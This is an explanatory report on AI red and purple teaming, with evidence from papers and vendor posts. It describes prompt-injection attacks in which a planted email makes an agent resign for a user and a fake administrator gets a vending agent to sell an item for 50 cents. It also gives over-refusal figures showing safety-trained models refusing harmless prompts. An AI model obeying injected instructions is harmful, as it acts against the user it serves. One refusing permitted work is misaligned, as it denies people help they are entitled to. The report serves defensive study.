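OpenAI trained a language model to act as an attacker and look for such injections. The attacker drafts one and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve its draft, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

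In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model. When it sees real attackers use a method, it adds that method to the cycle.

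OpenAI therefore had the attack, the telemetry, the repair and the means to deliver it in-house. Its post describes how the cycle works but gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI also says that prompt injection, like fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Figures came in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defenders, using about as much computing power as it spends on the corresponding stage of training for a main model. They call it the largest documented training run for safety. One step of the training goes as follows:

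1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing a password.
2. The attacker may alter one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It tests drafts on the defender and submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task from the altered point. It earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, and the attacker earns one for reaching its goal.
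5. Both models learn from the result.

In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red teamers had, though Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as an administrator and got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents.

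OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%, and none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. However, GPT-5.6 had learned from the same attacker that then tested it, so the results on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training are a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar threats. In those tests, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose above 50% and reached 89% at best.

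Independent researchers have found further signs of progress. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains a model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each success. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that neither RL-Hammer nor the newer tool PISmith finds a single working attack on the leading models, so neither has any successes to learn from. Ge and colleagues similarly ran short of material in their fourth round. But a tool's failure does not prove that a model is safe, since GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

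### Fixes that fit only the known attacks

Ge and colleagues tested a type of attack that uses a search program to choose a string of odd characters and adds it to the end of a harmful request. In the first round, it drew more harmful answers than any other method. After one round of retraining, it was much less effective because the strings were easy to recognise. But the repair was narrow, since training on these attacks did little to protect the model against requests in ordinary language. If the researchers had repeated only the same type of attack, the repair would have looked successful.

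Published defences have often had this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using human attackers and programs that adapted to each defence, and fully or substantially broke all of them. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the rate exceeded 90% for most of them once the attackers adapted.

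A proper retest therefore needs an attacker that can adapt to the fix. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes one round of what it calls purple teaming, in which a program attacked three models while posing as different kinds of people, the researchers trained each model on the results, and the program attacked again. Depending on the test, its success rate fell from 100% to between 34% and 76% against IBM's Granite, and from between 49% and 91% to between 8% and 31% against Qwen. Against Llama it fell by three percentage points at most, although the program needed two to four times as many attempts. The second attack revealed that the same training greatly reduced the success rate against one model and barely changed it against another.

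### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more prompts, including harmless ones. Microsoft checked for this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
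| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft concluded that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. That holds for the table as a whole, but the size of the tradeoff varies widely. Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many of the harmless ones.

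In the worst cases, the model refuses almost everything and becomes useless. Liu and colleagues applied a rival safety method to a Llama 3.1 model, which then gave almost no harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. When they removed the private reasoning step from their own method, the same Llama model answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful, even though the scoring rules penalised needless refusals. With the step restored, it answered 93.6%.

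An agent can learn to abandon its task whenever it reads something suspicious. This defeats the attack, but it also lets anyone who can email the user stop the work. For this reason, GPT-Red's defenders had to finish the task to earn their reward.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. Zorz (2026) describes their experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks absent from both training sets.

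| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith was a much better red team than RL-Hammer by the usual measures, yet the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Consistent with this, PISmith collected about 19 working attacks for each task it broke and RL-Hammer about 23, so PISmith's larger total came from breaking more tasks, which is possible with a single trick.

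Both tools have checks meant to force variety in their attacks, but these compare wording. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer could earn its reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while repeating the same trick.

To see why this misleads a developer, suppose a collection of 1,000 attacks uses ten techniques, with 910 attacks using one technique and 10 using each of the others. Retraining on the collection mostly teaches the model to resist the common technique, even though examples of that technique add little after the first few dozen. The model gets very little training on the other nine.

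The retest then hides the problem because it averages over all the attacks. If *w*ₖ is the share of attacks that use technique *k*, and *s*ₖ is how often that technique still works after the repair, the measured attack success rate is the sum of *w*ₖ*s*ₖ over all the techniques. If the repair stops the common technique completely and leaves the others untouched, the measured rate falls from 100% to 9%, the share of attacks that use the other techniques. But a real attacker can try each technique in turn and will succeed at least as often as the best remaining one does, which here is every time. A developer would do better to report a separate success rate for each technique.

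The evidence is suggestive, but the experiment was small. A gap of eight tasks in 40 could be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The two collections came from different tools and may have differed in more than repetition. By the researchers' own measure, neither collection added much new coverage after an early point. A cleaner test would take one tool's attacks, remove the near-copies and compare models trained on the full and reduced sets.

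Other work supports the idea that attackers tend to repeat the same tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with a single defender, and solved it by adding others with different strengths so that no one tactic worked on all of them. *AutoPI* likewise compares attack methods by the number of distinct vulnerabilities they find as well as by success rate. One method found only 24, less than a third as many as a competing method. Human attackers can also repeat themselves. Purpura and colleagues report that crowds of paid testers tend to write prompts from a template.

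The November researchers built a defense, PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model a larger reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so the training had not made it overly cautious. Ready-made injections succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded more often, hijacking up to four of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested against them.

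## What purple teaming adds to ordinary AI red teaming

An AI red team usually delivers a set of prompts, the failures they caused, an attack success rate and a report. What the developer does next is often unclear. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined 104 research papers and six early red-teaming exercises on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often withheld the details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked.

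Purple teaming could add five things, some of which AI developers already have.

| Possible addition | Current AI practice |
|---|---|
| An objective agreed with the defenders | Most exercises have a goal, but few published ones show that the defenders agreed to it |
| Knowledge shared during the attack | Happens where attackers and defenders are colleagues, but outsiders see little |
| Measurement of detection and response | Almost absent from published work |
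| A named owner for each fix | Microsoft makes its product teams responsible, but public reports seldom say who is |
| A retest | Common in safety training, seldom reported elsewhere |

### Objectives and shared knowledge

A review by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute found that AI red teams seldom report agreeing on terms before an attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* draws on that review to list what each side should promise. The host should define the scope, the adversary to imitate and the evidence it needs for repairs, and protect the testers from legal action. The red team should keep to those limits and put the host's goals first.

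Without such an agreement, testers may drift towards whatever is easiest. Some of the six early exercises asked people to find "harmful" behaviour in general to encourage variety, but testers with limited time kept returning to the kind of harm they could produce most quickly. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods and then simulated 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model. Changing only the instructions changed how often the attacks succeeded. They concluded that whoever writes the instructions limits which harms a test can find. Defenders who know the product can therefore improve a test by helping to write its objective, but they can also steer it away from their weak points.

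Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that the team works backwards from the damage an attack could do in a particular product to the attack methods. For instance, a model deserves more attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The team defines harmful content together with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether a product's defenders help choose the team's objectives.

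Some companies already share knowledge during the attack, without calling it purple teaming. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to AI red teaming, and found that several organisations barely separated red and blue teams. In one, staff attacked different parts of an app each day and then worked out together where and how to make fixes. Outside testers, by contrast, usually reach a model only through its public interface, so they may not know which filter stopped them.

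Red teams also have less to share with defenders about a language model than about a network. A red team that used PsExec can explain why it didn't trigger the alert. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, someone who finds a prompt that draws a harmful answer often cannot say why it worked, how likely it is to work again or which other prompts would do the same. Sharing is more useful for the software around the model. In one Microsoft operation, the red team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to find the names of a product's internal functions. It then used another injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Defenders following the attack as it happened could have checked which steps left a trace and looked for the easiest one to block.

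### Detection and response

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2020 definition from the security field, in which the goal of red teaming is to train and measure the people, processes and technology that defend an environment. AI red teams mostly measure whether the model gave a bad answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five Microsoft operations in detail but do not say whether the staff monitoring the product noticed any of them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that the fixes people proposed after an exercise rarely or never included monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

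The omission matters because an attacker on a hosted model can usually try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker's account closed. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying with one account eventually succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Suppose that 10% of attack attempts succeed against each of two chatbots. The first operator never closes an account, so a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed eventually. The second operator has a 50% chance of closing the account after each failed attempt, which reduces the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 18%. If the attacker can open ten accounts and the second operator cannot link them, that chance rises to 87%. An ordinary red team report would give both products the same score. A purple team exercise could measure *d*,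 the share of failed attempts that lead to closure, as well as how long the operator takes to act and whether it recognises the same attacker under a new name. It would also have to count the innocent customers whose accounts the operator closed.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, emphasises "integration with defensive operations" in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). The manual sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It appeared only in October 2026, so it is better evidence of what specialists now recommend than of what companies do.

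### Owners and retests

At Microsoft, the AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them, so at least a team is responsible for each problem. However, only one of the five detailed cases includes a repair, and it was for an ordinary software flaw. A video-processing product used an outdated version of the program FFmpeg, which let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

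A flaw in the model itself is harder to assign to an owner, because there may be no complete fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends recording the general weakness separately from each specific attack that exploits it. A team could then close the entry for one prompt injection attack but keep the entry for prompt injection in general open. The owner of the general entry would be responsible for making such attacks harder and limiting their damage, much as SCYTHE's framework treats an intruder's techniques.

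Problems found by outsiders are the most likely to have no one responsible for fixing them. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they published their paper 90 days later, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after that. Google later released models with the same weakness. Eight of 99 AI papers reported responsible disclosure, according to Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the Software Engineering Institute's review. Adversa AI sells AI security testing and has an interest in reporting such gaps, but the low figure fits the other evidence.

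Retests are common in safety training, where Microsoft and OpenAI attack each new version of a model. They are harder to find in reports of separate red team exercises. Four of the six early exercises had only one round. The other two had several, but used the first results to decide which risks to examine next rather than to check whether fixes had worked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* ends with a list of questions for future exercises, including who will carry out each fix and how to judge whether it worked.

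One explanation is that developers treat the retest as a separate job. Verma and colleagues compare red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new test cases, and evaluation to running existing tests. Microsoft divides the work similarly, with teams other than the red team running the standard safety tests. This can work well only if somebody adds the red team's attacks to those tests.

A retest of a language model also needs many repetitions, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. A single attempt will miss the remaining weakness 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the team must send the prompt 59 times, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Microsoft's red team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias, which would give a 92% chance in this example.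 OWASP's emphasis on reproducible findings should help, although a retest is not one of the manual's eight phases.

### Whether the new word adds a method

The main objection to the term "purple teaming" is that good red teaming already includes repair. An anonymous reader told Gates in 2016 that "purple" therefore adds emphasis but no method. The objection has become stronger since then, because OWASP puts remediation in a manual for red teams and the 2020 definition already includes training and measuring the defenders. A team that followed both would have most of the five additions without using the term.

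Microsoft's experience can support either side of the debate over whether purple teaming adds anything to ordinary red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that purple teaming, which they describe as continually applying offensive and defensive strategies, may raise the cost of attacks more than "a single round of red teaming". But a single round is a weak baseline. In the same passage, they recommend the break-fix cycles that Microsoft used for Phi-3, and they don't explain what purple teaming would add to them.

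The objection is much weaker as a description of actual practice. Most published exercises end with the report or describe the repair only vaguely. Some repairs may simply go unreported, since companies fix many things in private and researchers have little reason to name the engineer responsible. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* acknowledges that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. But customers and regulators cannot infer from the name "red teaming" alone that a company fixed the problems it found.

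The sceptics are therefore right that the term "purple teaming" is unnecessary, but AI red teaming still often lacks the method. Measuring detection and response is the largest addition, because neither the usual red team report nor the attack-and-fix cycles of safety training include it. A company that commissions a test could require all five elements in the contract without using the term.

### The costs of working together

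When attackers and defenders work together, the test loses the element of surprise, which is why the European rules for banks put the covert phase first. Warning the defenders doesn't change a model's weights, so in AI the loss of surprise mainly affects tests of the people who read alerts and close accounts.

Familiarity with a model can also narrow red teamers' attacks. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. Another interviewee, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A developer could pass such a test by blocking the listed words.

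In the same way, a team can drift towards testing for problems it has the means to fix. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that people mostly proposed training the model further after an exercise, and rarely or never considered refusing to deploy it in certain settings. A joint team that can only retrain the model has little reason to look for problems that retraining won't fix, such as an agent having email access it doesn't need.

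The most serious problem arises when a developer writes both the test and the defence. One interviewee said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another described breaking into the systems behind a weather forecasting product and pausing the sensors that fed its AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was built, when a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix.

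These accounts come from 17 people, some of whom recruited others, and more than half had under a year's experience. They show how the pressure works but not how common it is. Joint work might relieve some of it, since flaws found early are easier to fix and the two sides aren't competing. But the same managers would still decide which findings count. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

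### Combining joint and independent tests

An independent team can try attacks that the developer has not thought of and test the monitoring staff without warning. Its findings are also more credible to customers and regulators, provided that the team does not depend on the developer for its next contract. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation. Much of Microsoft's work would not meet that definition, even though its red team does not build the products it attacks.

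Outsiders know less about the product, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to protect good-faith security research. Some arrangements fall between internal and external testing. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents one of these, Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Such partners can bring knowledge the company lacks, but their independence depends on who sets the scope and who decides what to publish.

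A developer of a hosted product could combine the two kinds of test in this order:

1. During development, the developer's own attackers and defenders work together. They agree on an objective, give each fix an owner and retest it.
2. The developer stops changing the product, including its filters and monitoring. An outside team that has not seen the earlier tests writes its own instructions and attacks the product. Only a few managers know when.
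3. The outside team shows the developer what it did. They replay the attacks together, check what the monitoring staff saw and assign the new fixes.
4. The outside team repeats its attacks on the repaired product, first unchanged and then with variations. It reports the results to whoever decides on the release, who should not be the manager responsible for the launch date.

Starting with joint work removes the simple flaws while changes are still easy to make, so the outsiders can spend their limited time on harder ones. European banks instead run the covert test first, to keep it secret. A developer can work openly with its own red team for months without spoiling the later test, as long as the outsiders' methods and timing stay secret.

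No known study has compared this order with any other, and it would be expensive to follow for every small update. A developer might keep the outside test for new models and for changes that give an agent more access, and rely on joint tests in between. Companies are most likely to skip the final retest, because it comes when the launch is close and everyone believes the problems are fixed. Without it, the outside team's report covers only an earlier version of the product, and the only evidence about the version being released comes from the developer.

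## Monitoring and repair after an open-weight release

How well purple teaming suits an open-weight model depends on what the person running it wants. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant on downloaded weights has good reason to run a filter and install fixes, because it wants to keep outsiders from misusing the assistant or extracting patients' details. The clinic acts as a blue team, though perhaps a small and untrained one. Someone who downloads the same weights to get help with a crime is both the operator and the attacker, so there is no defender, and any fix that gets in the way will be ignored. Monitoring and updates therefore mainly help deployers like the clinic, and even for them every step of the purple teaming loop becomes harder once the weights are public.

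### What the developer can see

If an attack on the clinic's assistant succeeds, the only record is in the clinic's own logs, if it keeps any. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The paper was written by staff at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

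In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) described two very different reporting arrangements. People chatting with Meta's own AI products could report a bad answer in the app. Staff would review the report, and Meta would use the results in further training. For the open-weight Llama 2, Meta listed a web page for faults in the model, a form for risky output, a channel for security bugs and an email address for forbidden uses. Under the heading about monitoring for patterns of misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above." All the Llama 2 channels depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it, so an attack that its victim never noticed would go unreported.

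Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs of misuse by watching how people abuse similar hosted models and inspecting derivative models on public sites. Meta is well placed to do the first because it runs Muse Spark 1.2 as a service and has also published Muse Spark Open, and an attack that works on one may well work on the other. But watching the hosted model would not reveal an attack that exploits the clinic's booking software, and Tse and colleagues accept that indirect signs do not close the gap in monitoring.

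### Old copies and derivative models

Even if the developer learns of a flaw in an open-weight model and trains a corrected version, it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A host, by contrast, can give the correction to all its users at once.

Derivative models make repair harder. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. By September, the model's Hugging Face page listed 62 versions that other people had trained further and 54 that they had compressed to run on smaller machines. Correcting the original model does not change any of these versions. Each publisher would have to repeat its modifications on the corrected weights, and some will have lost interest by then.

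The clinic might also weaken the model's safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. If the clinic trains its assistant on old appointment messages, the assistant may stop refusing some harmful requests. The developer's retest of the original model would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to retest the clinic's copy, but the developer does not have it and the clinic may not know how to test it.

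Developers seldom seem to monitor and repair models after publishing them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research on Hugging Face which found that most maintenance concerns data and descriptions, and that changes to the weights become relatively rarer as a model ages. It also cites a study of 159,000 models, which found that training data was disclosed for only 14%. Deployers often have little information for judging whether a derivative has inherited a flaw.

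Old models also stay popular. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 6.56 million downloads for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had last updated in September 2024. Users can have good reasons to keep an old model, especially companies that have tested their whole product with it. But whatever Meta has learned about safety training since then went into other models, so these users would have to switch to benefit.

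### Downloads of guard models

There is no known survey of whether deployers follow Meta's 2023 advice to filter all inputs and outputs, or of how soon they update their filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the safeguards that developers report in the documentation of the most downloaded open-weight models, but this documentation provides little evidence of which safeguards deployers run.

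Download counts are the nearest substitute. The table compares the counts for guard models with those for language models from the same family. Some of the figures come from *Llama 3.1 Models*, a list kept by Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. The rest come from Hugging Face's pages for gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and from the *gpt-oss-120b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* pages of LM Studio, an app for running models on a personal computer.

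| Source | Language model | Guard model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featherless | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 6.2 million (March 2026) | Llama Guard 3: 45,000 (March 2026) | 138 to 1 |
| Hugging Face | gpt-oss-120b: 3.6 million (September 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: 5,595 (August 2026) | 648 to 1 |
| LM Studio | gpt-oss-120b: 2 million (August 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: 8,200 (August 2026) | 244 to 1 |

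Only the Featherless row compares the two models at the same time, and Featherless does not label its figures, though they appear to be downloads. The Hugging Face row compares a language model in its busy first weeks with a guard model that was ten months old, and it omits the guard's smaller version, which seems to be more popular. Newer guard models can get more downloads. In May 2026, the page for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* showed 76,428 downloads in a month.

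Even perfectly matched download counts would not show what share of deployers use a filter. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open-weight models, explains that automated tests and bots download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. One guard model can also protect several language models. Some deployers use a different filter, and a researcher testing a model alone may need none. Download counts also don't show whether the filter is switched on, which threshold the deployer chose or whether a newer version has replaced it.

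*The ATOM Report* nevertheless found that downloads closely follow other evidence of use. Download gaps of more than a hundred to one probably mean that most copies run without these particular guard models, but they don't show that fewer than 1% of deployers have a filter.

### An invented example with a better filter

Suppose a developer improves a filter so that it blocks 95% of attacks instead of 80%. When a company that hosts the model installs the new filter, all its users get the improvement. Among the open copies, 30% run the filter, and 20% of those are updated to the new version. If attacks fall evenly on all copies, the results are as follows.

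| | Attacks blocked before | Attacks blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 80% | 95% |
| Open copies | 24% | 24.9% |

The old filter blocks 80% of the attacks on 30% of the copies, or 24% of all attacks. After the new filter is released, 6% of copies have it and 24% still have the old one, so the two filters block 0.06 × 95% + 0.24 × 80% = 24.9% of all attacks. In general, if *g* is the share of copies with a filter and *u* is the share of those that update, improving the block rate from *b* to *b*′ raises overall blocking by *gu*(*b*′ − *b*). Here that is 0.3 × 0.2 × 15, or 0.9 percentage points.

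If every deployer with the filter updated it, overall blocking would rise to 28.5%. Adding the old filter to another 10% of copies would instead raise it to 32%. Even a perfect filter could not raise blocking above 30% unless more deployers used it. A developer that wants to protect people who use open copies may therefore achieve more by making its filter easier to install than by making it more accurate.

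The result changes if a few large companies run most of the copies people use. If hosts with the filter update promptly and receive 80% of all attacks, while the other 20% hit copies like those in the table, overall blocking rises from 68.8% to 81.0%, which is most of what a single host would gain. The share of traffic that passes through hosts that filter and update promptly matters far more than the number of copies, but nobody has published a good estimate of that share.

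Deployers can also have good reasons not to update. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 catches 4 percentage points more harmful English output than Llama Guard 3 and raises fewer false alarms. In seven other languages, including Spanish and Hindi, it catches an average of 43% of harmful output, 2 points less than Llama Guard 3. It also needs more computing power because it has 12 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. A clinic whose patients write in Spanish should test both versions before switching, but many clinics would not know how to do this.

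### Deployers and hosts as defenders

A deployer has one advantage over the developer in that it knows what its product is for. A clinic's assistant may have to tell patients not to eat before a blood test, so the clinic could drop Llama Guard 4's category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is more flexible because it applies whatever policy the deployer writes. It also shows its reasoning, which helps the deployer find out why it flagged a harmless message.

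Writing a policy is quicker than training a classifier, but it does not guarantee good results. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger safety model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. A clinic would have to test its policy on real messages and correct it, much as a blue team adjusts a detection rule. The larger model also needs an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that few clinics own.

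Outsiders can help as well, because anyone can attack a copy of an open model or filter without asking permission. They can look inside it and repeat an attack as often as they like, whereas a hosted service might close their accounts. Meta invites people to report weaknesses in Llama Guard and says it will look into improvements for future versions. Tse and colleagues regard this scrutiny as a benefit but caution that it depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. The scrutiny also improves only the next version, which deployers still have to install.

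Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers are the most promising blue teams. They have the same controls as any other host, and they may notice an attack repeated against several customers when each customer sees only one attempt. According to Tse and colleagues, monitoring and checks on users remain possible mainly at the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them. Microsoft's cloud service offers Meta's filter *Llama-Guard-3-8B* in its catalogue, but no known figures show how many hosts switch such a filter on by default.

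When a clinic runs a model through a host, the host can warn the clinic about an attacker but may be unable to close the attacker's account, because the attacker is usually the clinic's customer. Many organisations choose open weights so they can keep their data on their own computers, as a clinic might with medical records. This protects privacy, but it means there is no host to watch for attacks.

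Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a dangerous model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removing a flawed version stops new downloads and may alert deployers who are willing to fix the problem, but it doesn't change the copies they already run.

### The comparison with open-source software

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that open-source software has the same problems. Its maintainers rarely know who uses it and cannot force anyone to install a patch, and old versions stay in use for years. CISA's red team got into a federal agency through an unpatched web server, but few people would see this as a reason to stop publishing software.

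The comparison works well for the software around a model. For example, an ordinary patch can fix a flaw in the program that gives an agent access to email. The comparison also works fairly well for guard models, because a deployer can replace the filter without changing the language model behind it.

Patching works less well for the weights themselves. Retraining can change any of a model's answers, so a clinic that uses the model in an assistant would have to test the assistant again from the beginning. Someone who maintains a modified version of a program can often apply the original's patch to it, but corrected weights are harder to combine with somebody else's further training.

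Software also has an established system for telling people what to patch. A serious flaw gets a public number in a shared catalogue called CVE, which organisations can check against the software they run. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, contrasts this with the improvised way people report flaws in AI. Even with a number, a flaw in a base model would be hard to trace through derivatives with new names. The licence for Llama 4 helps a little by requiring the name of any published derivative to begin with "Llama". Researchers have also developed methods for identifying a derivative's base model. Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat these methods, though an honest publisher has no reason to.

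### Shared reporting of flaws

Several proposals aim to give AI a flaw-reporting system like the one for software. A 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard reports of flaws and better ways to share them. In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommended that central offices distribute reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the paper's suggested tag "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model.

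In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and built a new one. The existing forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each covered only that company's own systems. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so anyone who found a widespread flaw had to report it to each company separately.

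FLARE-AI replaces this with one form, which works roughly as follows:

1. The person reporting answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs reports about such material to the proper authorities and does not accept them itself.
2. The form then asks only the relevant questions. Six answers are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
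3. The system produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it.
4. The person chooses the recipients and sends the report to all of them together, or downloads it and sends it privately.

The clinic would benefit most from a report to the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff can review a report, give the flaw a CVE number and notify the companies whose products contain the affected model. The clinic might then hear about the flaw from its booking software supplier, even if it has never dealt with the model's developer.

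Much of this is still a plan. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described the flaw-reporting system in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The hardest problem for open weights is that a model can pass on its flaws when somebody trains it further, and they leave this for future work.

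Reporting partly makes up for the missing telemetry. The developer learns about some attacks it could not have seen, but only those that somebody noticed, understood and reported. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of reports could also attract attackers looking for unfixed weaknesses. That danger lasts longer with open weights, since some copies will never receive the fix.

### ROOST and shared safety tools

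A report is of little use to a deployer that lacks the staff or software to act on it. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) builds free tools so that smaller companies don't have to write their own. Maginative reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set it up in February 2025 with $27 million.

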